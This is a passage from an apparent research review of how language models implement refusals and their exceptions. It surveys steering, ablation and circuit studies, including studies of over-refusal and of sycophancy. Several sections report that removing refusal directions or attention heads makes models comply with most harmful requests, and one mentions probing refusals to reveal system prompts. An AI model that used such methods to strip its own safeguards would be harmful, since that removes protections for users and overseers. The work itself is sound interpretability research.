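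Lee and colleagues found the condition vector by comparing the model's activations on 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts with its activations on ordinary instructions. They then measured how often Hermes 2 Pro refused 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones.

| Hermes 2 Pro | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Refusal direction always added | 98.0% | 91.8% |
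| Refusal direction added on condition | 83.3% | 2.4% |

The gate works well but not perfectly. With it, refusals of harmful prompts are about 15 percentage points lower than when the direction is always added. The control can still work, because a researcher can record f for every prompt and so know exactly when the gate opened.

To imitate a default with an exception, she can reverse the comparison. Lee and colleagues did this to restrict a model to one subject, so that it refuses by default and makes an exception for, for example, health questions. She can remove the default by setting α to zero and the exception by forcing f to 1. For a health question, f is already 0 and nothing enters the stream, so setting α to zero changes nothing and the residual pressure is exactly zero.

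She can use this to check ablation. An unmodified model has no α to set, so she has to estimate a refusal direction and subtract it from the stream, which may also remove whatever else the model encodes along that direction. If she does the same to the built gate and the log-odds on health questions change, the size of that change is the size of the method's error. She should use subjects that the unmodified model answers freely, because otherwise its own refusals will mix with the built ones.

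The gate's location is also known. In the Hermes example, replacing the layer-7 activations of a harmful prompt with those of a harmless one should switch off the added refusal. The same replacement at layer 8 should leave it on, because the check has already run. If a patching experiment locates the gate at layer 12, the experiment has failed.

The same method can produce a scale. One rule could add the refusal direction when a message asks for medical details, and another could subtract a slightly smaller amount of it when the message mentions consent. If both conditions hold, the stream receives the difference. The tests should then give these results:

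| Test | Built gate | Built scale |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the exception in a permitted case | Refusal returns | Refusal returns |
| Remove the default in a permitted case | No shift | Refusal log-odds fall |
| Interaction contrast | As large as the default's ordinary effect, but negative | Close to zero |
| Add an exception that nobody built in | Still refuses | Still refuses |

Later layers may distort the sum, so the contrast for the built scale is only close to zero, and its exact value helps interpret other results. If the built scale gives −1.5, a contrast of −2 in an unmodified model is poor evidence of a gate. Lee and colleagues found that rules for adding and removing refusal can interfere when a model runs them together, making the added refusals less effective.

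Conditional steering is also a hard negative control for reach, because a condition vector checks for only one thing but works on new wording. It matched harmful prompts that weren't used to find it. If a researcher rewords an exception and the model accepts it, this shows that the model doesn't depend on the exact phrase, but the model may still be using a fixed cue.

The reversed gate can be even more misleading. When Lee and colleagues restricted a model to one subject, it also refused prompts about gambling, financial advice, privacy violations and malware, none of which they had used to build the condition vectors. It refused them because it refuses anything that doesn't resemble the permitted subject, including a request for a soup recipe, and not because it recognised four new reasons to refuse. Such a model would pass a test that used only new things to refuse, so a test of reach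 needs new reasons to set the default aside. Restricting the model to hate speech blocked other subjects more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions, because hate speech is further from them in meaning. A false exception is therefore most likely to get through such a gate if it closely resembles a real one.

### Defaults written in logic

A hand-built gate contains no moral reasoning, so it can't show how the tests treat a system that has some. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes an architecture that moves moral reasoning out of the neural network and into a Moral Module, which uses Horty's default logic to determine which types of action are permissible. The AI agent then picks the permitted action that best serves its goals, and a Guard blocks any action that isn't permitted. A Moral Advisor, who may be a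 person or a committee, corrects the module's defaults when the agent does something wrong.

The running example is an imaginary AI therapist with two defaults, to protect private information and to follow the patient's explicit wishes. The second ranks higher. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. The privacy default covers his location, so the therapist does nothing, because it can't get help to him without revealing where he is. The advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable harm. In response, the module adds a third default, to report such harms, and ranks it above privacy.

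The patient then sends the same message but adds "please do not intervene". Reporting now outranks privacy, but the module has no ranking between reporting and the patient's wishes, because the default to follow those wishes had not applied in the case that the advisor corrected. The module therefore permits the agent to choose between reporting and not intervening.

The privacy default contains a variable, so it covers a name, an address, a diagnosis or anything else that counts as private. But a fact can't work as an exception until some default makes that kind of fact a reason. The danger to the patient was in his first message, and the module couldn't use it until the advisor supplied a default about harm.

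The system also needs a component that translates the patient's words into terms such as "private" and "foreseeable harm", and this translator affects the results of a novelty test. Suppose somebody asks for Mr Hale's diagnosis and mentions that he described the illness in his published memoir. If the translator no longer classifies the diagnosis as private, the privacy default won't apply and the assistant can answer. The assistant would then pass the memoir test even though its logic contains no default about published information. A good translator can handle new instances of a familiar kind of reason, so a researcher has to use a new kind of reason to find the limits of the logic.

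GRACE ranks competing defaults and discards the lower one, so the test for residual pressure can wrongly classify an outweighed default as disabled. With the third default in place, the patient's first message triggers both the privacy and harm-reporting defaults, and the module permits only reporting. Deleting the privacy default doesn't change this result, but keeping it and reversing the ranking makes the module protect the location again.

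Jahn and colleagues mention two proof-of-concept implementations of GRACE, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They are still developing a full version, which they plan to evaluate. For now, GRACE is more useful as a worked example than as a laboratory control. Its defaults are also formulas in a separate program, so it is suitable for checking tests that add or delete rules, but checking probes and patching requires a network that implements the same rules in its activations.

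### A default that a model learned

Training can also produce a default with an exception. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They approximated the model's feed-forward blocks with 30 million "features", units that often respond to a single recognisable concept, and traced how the active features affect one another. The traces are hypotheses about how the model works, and they tested these hypotheses by raising or lowering features in the model itself.

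When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, a name it doesn't know, the model apologised that it could find no record of him. A group of "can't answer" features drives this reply. Other features, active in nearly any conversation between a user and the assistant, turn this group on, so declining to answer is the model's default. "Unknown name" features add to the effect, and they also seem to turn on by default whenever a name appears.

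When the question is about the basketball player Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known answer" and "known entity" features. These inhibit the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and the model replies "Basketball". Lindsey and colleagues then changed the features directly:

| Question | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Raise "known answer" and "known entity" | Names a sport, apparently at random |
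| Michael Jordan's sport | Lower "known answer" | Sometimes replies with words such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Raise "unknown name" | Does not refuse |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Raise "known answer" | Invents an answer instead of admitting ignorance |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Lower "known answer" and "known entity" a lot | Declines instead of naming a paper he didn't write |

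Four of the five results fit the proposed circuit. A familiar name seems to disable the default, since it inhibits the default's own signal. However, some "can't answer" features may have stayed partly active on the Jordan question, in which case familiarity only weakens the default. A researcher could test this by removing those features while the model answers about Jordan and checking whether the log-odds of declining fall.

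The failed intervention is harder to interpret. If a familiar name fully disables the default, raising "unknown name" should have no effect. But the "unknown name" features may instead contribute too little to cause a refusal alone. Lindsey and colleagues did not expect the result, and they note that their other interventions also needed strengths well above the features' normal activity. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

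An earlier experiment on a different model gave a stronger effect. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for directions in Google's Gemma 2 models that separate known from unknown players, films, songs and cities. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Steering the two-billion-parameter chat model along the "unknown entity" direction made it refuse almost 100% of the time. As a negative control, they steered along ten random directions at the same layer and strength. Removing the "unknown entity" direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals.

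The figure of almost 100% comes from 100 questions about unknown entities. None of them involved the exception, familiarity, so the result shows that the direction can cause refusal, but not that it can overcome familiarity. Ferrando and colleagues do give an example in which steering made the model decline to answer about a well-known basketball player. However, they used steering strengths roughly twice the normal length of the vectors in the stream, and a push that large might overcome an exception that disables the default as well as one that outweighs it. The effects were also weaker in the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B.

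Both models seem to decline unless something stops them, which is how a default behaves. But the wiring doesn't show that they have anything more flexible than a gated classifier. A burglar alarm is also on by default, and only the correct code turns it off. Familiarity may likewise be the only cue that stops these models from declining. The Gemma directions cover four types of entity, and the "unknown" direction responds even to the misspelt "Michael Joordan" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". But all of these cases involve one kind of fact, whether the entity is familiar, much as a condition vector covers many wordings of one subject.

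The Karpathy question shows how familiarity with a name can work as a false exception when the model lacks the good reason for answering, which is knowing the answer. Asked to name one of Karpathy's papers, the model chose a famous one by other people, and several of its "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, such errors can occur when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person.

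A better test of reach would give the model a reason to answer that doesn't depend on fame. The message could mention that Michael Batkin rows for his university and then ask which sport he plays. If the model declined, that would suggest only familiar names get it to answer. If it said "rowing", the researcher could check whether the "known answer" features had become active. If they had, that would mean they respond to information in the message as well as to remembered names. Even then, the exception would be that an answer is available, which is only one kind of reason.

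In the circuit for harmful requests, Lindsey and colleagues found that features for particular dangers, which the model probably learned from its general training text, activate broader "harmful request" features. These broader features appear to form during later training as an assistant, and they trigger refusal. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses if the advertisement recommends both, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Signs of harm activate this circuit, whereas the "can't answer" features are on by default, so a test that works on the known-entity circuit might fail on refusals of harmful requests.

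The known-entity circuit is also a weaker control than the built gate because nobody designed it. Lindsey and colleagues inferred its structure with interventions much like the ones the researcher wants to check, so agreement between their results and the researcher's could partly reflect shared errors. They also say their tracing method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they published are successes.

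### A very small moral model

Researchers can check a proposed mechanism far more thoroughly in a very small network. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer network with about 104,000 parameters on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The network receives counts of 23 types of character, such as "man", "doctor" or "criminal", on each side of the dilemma, rather than sentences. It predicts people's choices with 77% accuracy on scenarios outside its training data.

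The network outputs a single number, the log-odds of preferring one side, so the researcher can compute an interaction contrast without choosing tokens. For instance, she could measure whether making a character a criminal subtracts a fixed amount from that side or changes how much the other characters count. She can also look for backup mechanisms that would hide the effect of removing a single part, by removing neurons two at a time. Each feed-forward block has 256 neurons and therefore 32,640 pairs, few enough to remove each pair in turn.

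Goel and colleagues' results show why probes need such checks. They extracted a moral weight for each character type from the network and used a weighted sum to predict its choices. The sum agreed with the network 92.1% of the time, compared with 77.7% for always guessing the more common choice. They then found that a simple classifier could recover the sum's prediction from 45 neurons in the second layer with about 95% accuracy. Removing those neurons should have changed many choices if they were the mechanism, but the network's agreement with the sum fell only to 90.8%.

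Removing the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect, so the small drop is probably real. The paper estimates that the neurons identified by the probe account for only about 8% of the network's margin over guessing. The rest of the network may carry the same information, or these neurons may encode a result that other parts have already computed. The probe alone could have led a researcher to claim to have found the network's moral reasoning.

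The paper's claims about where biases arise have a similar weakness. Goel and colleagues place the bias against criminals almost entirely in the first layer, using a score that multiplies the variation in an attention head's weights by their correlation with biased choices. The score involves no intervention, but the network is small enough to test the claim directly by disabling the implicated head and checking whether the bias disappears.

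The network is less useful for studying exception reach, because its input format cannot represent reasons its designers left out. Nobody can enter the fact that a passenger volunteered to take the risk, or word a false exception so that it resembles a real one. A good result on override mode also may not carry over to a language model. Lindsey and colleagues found several pathways working in parallel on almost every prompt they studied in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and removing one may change little if another produces the same answer.

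## Locating the parts of a refusal and removing them

In the toy network, removing the default signal meant setting D to 0. The signals in a language model have no labels, so a researcher has to find the default signal before removing it. She looks for three kinds of parts: detection parts, which register that a request is harmful, private or otherwise sensitive; routing parts, which carry that information to later layers; and output parts, which raise the probability of words such as "I can't help with that".

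A researcher can use probes and differences between average activations to find candidate detection components. To find output components, she can measure how much each component's update directly raises the scores of refusal words. Routing components are harder to find because their updates may affect the reply only through other components.

She then intervenes on each candidate and compares the result with a control, since disturbing a network almost anywhere can change its answers. If she removed an attention head, she removes random heads at a similar depth as the control. If she added a vector, she adds a random vector of the same length, called a matched-norm control. Random directions are a weaker control for ablating a direction, because a vector of 4,096 numbers typically has a component along a random direction of only about 1/64 of its length, so subtracting that component removes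 almost nothing. A fairer control would remove an equally large component that encodes something else, such as the language of the request.

Finally, she scores complete answers as well as internal measures. Log-odds can reveal a change too small to alter the answer, but they cover only the start of the reply. A model that opens with "Patient records can be complicated" may still decline in its second sentence.

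### One refusal direction, then several

Most later work on refusal builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024). They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average activation on harmless instructions from the average on harmful ones, which gave a candidate direction for every layer and every formatting token between the instruction and the reply. They kept the candidate that best controlled refusal both when removed and when added, while changing little else. Removing it made the models answer many harmful requests they had refused before, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

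These experiments show that one direction can control refusal, but not what that direction represents. The models refused nearly all of the harmful instructions and hardly any of the harmless ones, so a difference between the two averages would reflect both harmfulness and refusal.

According to *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found in 2025 that several independent directions, rather than just one, mediate refusal, as do whole cones of directions. A cone contains every mixture of a few basic directions in positive amounts. With basic directions b₁ and b₂, for example, it contains 2b₁ + b₂ but not b₁ − b₂. Wollschläger and colleagues also found that two directions at right angles may not be independent, so removing one can alter the effect of the other.

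In the test of override mode, ablating one direction may therefore remove only part of the default. If the ablation lowers the refusal log-odds by 2 in a permitted case, the residual pressure could be much larger than 2, because the rest of the cone may still be raising the log-odds of refusal.

### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmless requests that chat models refused and harmful requests that they accepted. They tested three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). Llama 3, for instance, refused a harmless question about how to "strangle" options, a trading strategy in financial markets. The harmful requests that the models accepted were mostly of kinds that chat models are known to accept.

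They recorded activations at two positions, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token before the reply. A few formatting markers separate the two. At each position they computed one centre for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then gave any further request, with activation vector h, the score

> s = cos(h, refused harmful centre) − cos(h, accepted harmless centre)

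where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A positive score places the request with the refused harmful ones. It doesn't reveal whether the request is there because it is harmful or because the model is about to refuse it, which is why the mismatched requests matter. On average, they fell as follows:

| Request | At the end of the instruction | Just before the reply |
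|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model accepted it | With the refused harmful requests | With the accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless, but the model refused it | With the accepted harmless requests | With the refused harmful requests |

The activations group requests mainly by harmfulness at the first position and mainly by refusal at the second. In Llama 2, the grouping by refusal appeared only in the later layers.

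Zhao and colleagues also used a version of the score to classify the harmful instructions that each model had accepted. It labelled 93.9% of them harmful in Llama 2, but only 59.3% in Llama 3 and 54.6% in Qwen2. Poor detection could therefore explain more than two fifths of the acceptances in Llama 3 and Qwen2. In the remaining cases, the model apparently detected the harm and answered anyway.

We would expect this if an exception had outweighed or disabled a default, but also if the harmfulness signal had failed to reach the parts that produce refusals. The requests the model accepted in Zhao and colleagues' study were plain harmful instructions with no stated reason for setting a rule aside, so we can't use them to tell these possibilities apart.

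To test whether the models use this information, Zhao and colleagues steered them. Their harmfulness direction was the difference between the two centres at the end of the instruction, and their refusal direction was the corresponding difference just before the reply. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1. For comparison, new instructions that the model refused had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction, and those it accepted averaged −0.14.

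Both directions can make a model refuse harmless instructions. At the best layer in Llama 3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in Llama 2 and Qwen2. This is consistent with harmfulness being an input to the decision, since a model may need more than one input before it refuses.

Steering along either direction can make the model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a task in which harmfulness and refusal would lead to different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the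 refusal direction mostly left it at "No". For harmful requests, steering against the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", but steering against the refusal direction did not.

This result is stronger evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction. Steering along the harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", an agreeable word that a general push towards refusal would not produce. The evidence about the refusal direction is harder to interpret because a refusal signal might itself promote the word "No". If the refusal direction did make a harmless request look more harmful, its push towards "No" could hide the change. Consistent with this, steering harmless requests against the refusal direction tended to produce "Certainly", although doing so should not make a request look more dangerous. Neutral labels such as A and B would make the test cleaner.

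Zhao and colleagues call their work an existence proof for models of this size, but it identifies two places where a researcher can intervene, one more than the 2024 experiments did. A researcher who wants to remove a default should start with the harm signal and leave the refusal signal in place.

### The heads between detection and refusal

Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the components that connect detection to refusal in Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B. In each model, one attention head in a middle layer affects several later heads that strengthen the signal towards refusal. Frank calls the first head a gate and the later heads amplifiers.

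The search used 120 pairs of prompts, each with a sensitive prompt and an innocuous one of similar form. Frank first ranked heads by their direct contribution to the scores of refusal words, then weakened the detection direction within each promising head. Next, Frank swapped individual heads' activations between the two prompts of a pair and measured the probability of the answer the model would have given to the innocuous prompt. Moving the gate's activation from the innocuous run into the sensitive one should make that answer more probable, and the reverse swap should make it less probable. The gate was the candidate with the strongest effect across the two swaps combined.

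The effects are small. In Qwen, the first swap closed 1.13% of the gap between the two prompts, and the reverse swap opened 0.34% of it. These figures are very unlikely to be noise, since none of 10,000 random reassignments of the signs gave a combined effect as large. Frank made the swaps for only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads, so one of the others may be a stronger trigger.

The last step was to remove the gate and see whether the later heads contributed less. Contributions fell for five of the six heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. In a small control on 20 pairs, removing the Qwen gate reduced the later heads' contributions by 10.5% on average. Removing ten random heads at similar depths, one at a time, reduced them by 3.9% on average and 7.7% at most.

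The first screen alone would have missed the Qwen gate, which ranked 292nd out of 1,152. Suppose head A writes a vector that has no direct effect on any word's score, and head B reads this vector and adds 4 to the refusal score. Output attribution assigns 4 to B and 0 to A, although removing A would lose all 4. Similarly, the Qwen gate contributes less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal words because it affects refusal mainly through the heads above it. The gate attends to the sensitive word in the prompt, while the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting and position.

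The word "gate" could suggest that this head decides whether the model refuses, and Frank is clear that it does not. The effect on the later heads is partial, and the feed-forward blocks supply about 23% of Qwen's direct push towards refusal on varied prompts. Written answers from Phi make the point more plainly. Frank gave the model harmful requests and had two people, who didn't know which heads were missing, label 33 answers for each condition:

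| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| The gate | 32 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| An older selection of 26 heads | 14 |

None of these conditions removed ten random heads, so general damage could explain some of the fall to 8. The groups of five and seven heads are a partial control, and they make it unlikely that damage explains most of the fall. A similar experiment on Gemma reduced refusals only from 30 out of 30 to 29.

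The Qwen results are also limited because the unmodified model refused only 9 of its 120 sensitive prompts, which were about Chinese politics. On the other 111, Frank measured a small shift towards refusal in a model that would have answered or evaded anyway.

Frank's gate also differs from the gate in a gated classifier in that it responds to sensitive content and helps turn refusal on, rather than responding to an exception and turning refusal off. In the toy network, Frank's gate would belong to D. None of the prompt pairs varied an exception while keeping the sensitive request the same, so finding the gate is not evidence that these models handle exceptions by disabling.

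### Removing the signal and putting it back

Ablation shows that refusal depends on a part of the network, but that dependence may have several explanations. Researchers can narrow these down by removing many connections and then restoring a single number. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (September 2026).

They started with a refusal direction at layer 15, found by the 2024 method, and subtracted it throughout the model. They then ranked the connections between components below layer 15 by how much each one helps rebuild the refusal number h·r, the amount of the refusal direction in a token's vector. To test the ranking, they removed the top 3,000 connections and measured the average refusal log-odds on 64 harmful prompts.

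| Condition | Mean refusal log-odds |
|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 4.943 |
| Top 3,000 connections removed | −9.734 |
| 3,000 random connections removed (three sets) | 4.55 to 4.70 |
| Top 3,000 removed, layer-15 refusal number restored | 4.099 |
| Top 3,000 removed, whole layer-15 state restored | 4.943 |

Restoring one number per token recovered 94.2% of the loss, so on these prompts nearly everything those connections contribute to the opening of a refusal passes through the refusal direction at layer 15. A different experiment tested sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user. The model ran with an instruction to be sycophantic, but parts of its state were replaced with values from a matched run with the opposite instruction. Replacing only the number along a sycophancy direction removed about 30% of the difference that the instructions made to the model's preference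 for a sycophantic answer, whereas replacing the whole state removed about 81%. Adding or subtracting that direction still changes sycophantic behaviour strongly, so a direction can be an effective way to change a behaviour even if it accounts for only a minority of what normally causes it.

Log-odds alone are not enough to measure refusal. After the removal, the model still refused 20.3% of the prompts when it wrote full answers, although it would begin a refusal less than 0.01% of the time if every prompt had the average log-odds of −9.734. The model probably started some replies without refusing and declined later, or a few prompts kept high log-odds despite the low average. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured the 94.2% recovery only at the start of the reply, so it might differ in complete answers.

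The refusal rates also vary between experiments that apparently use the same intervention. Subtracting the refusal direction throughout the model left 6.3% refusals in one set of 64 answers and 31.25% in another. A difference of ten or twenty points between two conditions in separate runs would therefore be weak evidence that the conditions have different effects.

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu caution that their circuit rebuilds the refusal signal after an artificial intervention, and that the model may use other connections to form that signal from a harmful request. They also found a separate set of 8,000 connections in later layers that transmits the effect of steering the model away from refusal. Removing this set blocked the steering completely, but the model may not rely on the same connections without steering.

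### Answers that neither refuse nor help

*Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) studies messages in which people disclose suicidal thoughts. People who write these messages are usually looking for support, so a refusal may leave them without any. The researchers computed a refusal direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding any about suicide or self-harm, and then tested whether it also affects replies to these disclosures.

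In the two models on which the researchers intervened, a signal learned mainly for dangerous requests also contributes to refusals of people in distress. Removing the direction that carries this signal reduced Phi-4-mini's refusals of ordinary harmful requests from 95% to 12%, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 87% to 2%. Removing a random direction instead left the rates at 94% and 89%. Phi explicitly refused between 19.7% and 31.3% of disclosures of distress, depending on the dataset, before the direction was removed, and at most 0.7% afterward.

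The researchers also gave the models a response protocol written with clinicians, which covers how to acknowledge a disclosure, check on immediate safety and connect the person with support. The protocol lowered the amount of the refusal direction in the activations. To find out whether this was how it reduced refusals, they measured the average decrease, subtracted the same amount when the protocol was absent, and added it back when the protocol was present. The results for Phi on posts from Reddit were:

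| Condition | Any refusal | Replies with at least one flagged risk |
|---|---|---|
| No protocol | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| No protocol, refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| No protocol, random direction removed | 31.4% | 47.8% |
| No protocol, the protocol's decrease imitated | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Protocol | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Protocol, the decrease cancelled | 10.5% | 3.7% |

"Any refusal" includes replies that only refer the person elsewhere or stay generic. An AI judge flagged risks such as inattention and inaccurate information. The sample was chosen to include many disclosures that Phi had refused, so the rates are higher than in ordinary use.

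In Phi, the protocol seems to reduce refusals partly by lowering activation along the refusal direction. Imitating this decrease removed many refusals, and cancelling it brought some back. Random shifts of equal size, the matched-norm control, did not have the same effect. In Llama, random shifts reduced refusals about as much as imitating the decrease did, and cancelling the decrease restored none. Without the control, the Llama result would have looked like support for the same mechanism.

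After the ablation removed refusals, a larger share of replies contained a flagged risk in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, and replies acknowledged suicide or self-harm less often in all six. The protocol kept risks low even when Goel and colleagues restored part of the refusal signal, so it must also affect the reply in other ways.

The table shows that counting only explicit refusals would overstate the effect of removing the direction. On the Reddit posts, Phi's explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but its broader refusals fell only from 35.3% to 18.6%. Many of the replies still counted as refusals did not openly decline but failed to engage with the person.

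Khindkar and Povarova found something similar in Gemma-2-9B-IT when they asked the model to reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. They removed 250 features associated with such questions. A classifier that searches for refusal phrases recorded a fall in refusals from 100% to 35%. An AI judge that read the answers gave a very different picture:

| Answers to questions about the system prompt | Before | After |
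|---|---|---|
| Formal refusal | 65% | 40% |
| Deflection | 35% | 50% |
| Neither | 0% | 10% |

Deflection means steering the conversation elsewhere without an explicit refusal. Before the ablation, all the answers were refusals or deflections, and afterwards 90% still were. These percentages are rough because there were only 20 questions, but the phrase classifier clearly overstated how far the model had moved towards answering. For harmful requests, the corresponding ablation led to less deflection. The judge classified 70% of the answers as formal refusals, 5% as deflections and 25% as neither.

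Khindkar and Povarova also showed that a direction can change how a model refuses without changing whether it refuses. They added the direction for harmful content while Gemma answered questions about its system prompt. The model mostly continued to refuse, but words and phrases about danger and harm rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random vectors of the same length, the rate was between 1.13 and 2.16. Researchers could easily mistake a component that makes refusals sound more concerned about harm for one that makes the model refuse because of harm.

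Scoring each answer in two ways guards against some of these mistakes. Arditi and colleagues checked answers for refusal phrases and used a separate model to check for harmful content. An answer with neither is probably a deflection, a safe partial answer or nonsense, and someone has to read it. For Mr Hale's diagnosis, the second check would test whether the answer contains the diagnosis. It would catch "Have you tried speaking to him directly?", which the first check would count as compliance.

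### Removing the default and the exception separately

An experiment on override mode needs matched messages with and without an exception. In the ordinary case, an employer asks for Mr Hale's diagnosis, and in the permitted case Mr Hale has also consented. The researcher then removes the default signal, the exception signal, both, or neither, and repeats each removal with a matched control.

She should not use the refusal direction as her default signal, because it may carry the total push towards refusal after the exception has acted. In the toy network, that total in the permitted case is 6 − 5 = 1 under outweighing and 0 under disabling. Erasing it moves the log-odds by −1 or 0, whereas removing the default's own contribution moves them by −6 or 0. If the exception subtracted 6 instead of 5, erasing the total would change nothing under either mode, so the test could not distinguish them.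 She therefore needs a signal from before the default and exception combine. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is a plausible candidate when the default concerns harm, and a privacy rule may have its own equivalent.

Two of the eight conditions serve mainly as checks. Removing the exception signal from the ordinary case should not change the log-odds, because that message contains no exception. If they do change, the intervention has removed something else. Removing both signals from the permitted case should give the same log-odds as a message with neither signal, which is −3 in the toy network under both modes.

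The published experiments discussed above fill the grid unevenly:

| Signal removed | Ordinary case | Permitted case |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | All six studies | Goel and colleagues, if their protocol counts as an exception |
| Default | Arditi and colleagues, Frank, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu, Khindkar and Povarova and Goel and colleagues, mostly at or near the refusal direction | Empty |
| Exception | Empty | Goel and colleagues, in part |
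| Both | Empty | Empty |

Zhao and colleagues appear only in the first row because they steered along their directions instead of removing them. Steering against the harmfulness direction comes closest to removing a default signal, but they measured the model's answer to a question about harm, not whether it refused the request.

The experiment with the clinicians' protocol comes closest to filling the permitted column. The protocol decreases activation along the refusal direction. Subtracting that decrease in the ordinary case imitates an exception, and adding it back in the permitted case cancels part of one. Phi's refusals then moved in the expected directions. But the result doesn't show whether the protocol outweighed the tendency to refuse or disabled it, since either could decrease this activation. The protocol is also an odd exception because it is an instruction about how to reply,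 whereas consent is a fact that removes a reason. And the refusals the protocol prevents were arguably mistakes anyway, since a disclosure of suicidal thoughts is not a request for anything dangerous.

The empty cell in the second row is where a measurement of residual pressure would go. None of the six studies took a message in which a recognised exception had made the model comply, removed the default signal, and measured how far the refusal log-odds fell.

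### When another component takes over

A researcher who runs the experiment for that cell may find no shift, which is what disabling predicts. But a backup component, which contributes little in a normal run and takes over when another component is missing, could produce the same result. Suppose head A supplies the default's 6 points in the toy network, and head B supplies 6 points only when A is absent. Under outweighing, removing A from the permitted case leaves the log-odds at −2 because B replaces A's 6 points, so the default seems to have had no force.

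The ordinary case reveals this backup, because removing A there leaves the log-odds at +3 instead of lowering them to −3. A partial backup is harder to notice but does less harm. If B supplies only 4 points, removing A lowers the log-odds by 2 in both cases. The researcher would underestimate the residual pressure, but she could still see that it is as large as the default's effect in the ordinary case, which suggests that the default is being outweighed. A backup that works only when an exception is present is more dangerous, because the ordinary case would not reveal it.

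Frank's measurements may show partial compensation, although Frank does not describe it that way. When the gate was removed, one of the later heads tested in each model contributed more to refusal. In Qwen, this increase offset about three tenths of the combined fall in the other five heads' contributions. Some of the increase could be an artefact, because removing any head changes how the network rescales the final vector. In Gemma, the measured contributions of two heads that come before the gate, and so can't depend on it, also changed slightly.

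One remedy is to hold every other component at its recorded value while removing A, so that B can't respond. But this also stops the amplifiers from responding, and Frank's gate acts largely through them. Removing the gate with the later heads frozen would therefore seem to have almost no effect.

Removing components one at a time and then together is safer. If removing A or B alone changes nothing, but removing both lowers the log-odds of refusal by 6, then each can compensate for the loss of the other. The researcher has to measure these effects in log-odds, because refusal rates can show the same pattern when neither component is a backup. Suppose a model refuses a request with log-odds of 8, and each of two heads independently adds 6. Removing either head leaves the log-odds at 2 and the refusal rate at 88%, while removing both lowers them to −4 and 2%. Phi's 32 refusals without its gate,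 and its 8 without ten heads, could be due to this effect, to backups, or to many heads that each contribute a little.

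## Testing what the refusal decision reads

Locating the parts of a network that produce a refusal does not show which facts about a request can change it. Suppose a model's refusal decision depends only on a harm score H between 0 and 1, and the refusal log-odds are −3 + 6H. A request for Mr Hale's diagnosis scores 1, so the model refuses it. His consent, his published memoir or a court order can make the model comply only by lowering H. If the component that computes H responds to none of them, they cannot affect the decision. Many more facts can affect a decision that also uses information about promises, fairness, honesty and who is entitled to what.

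A decision "reads" some information if changing that information inside the network changes the decision. A model may represent far more about morality than its refusals read. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found signs of this gap in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Directions that separate moral from neutral text had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict general text. Later training as an assistant rotated them by about 40 degrees, after which they stayed the same. The refusal direction, by contrast, had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained model. Assistant training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal mechanism, and it may not have connected that mechanism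 to the moral information already there.

### Swapping part of the difference between two requests

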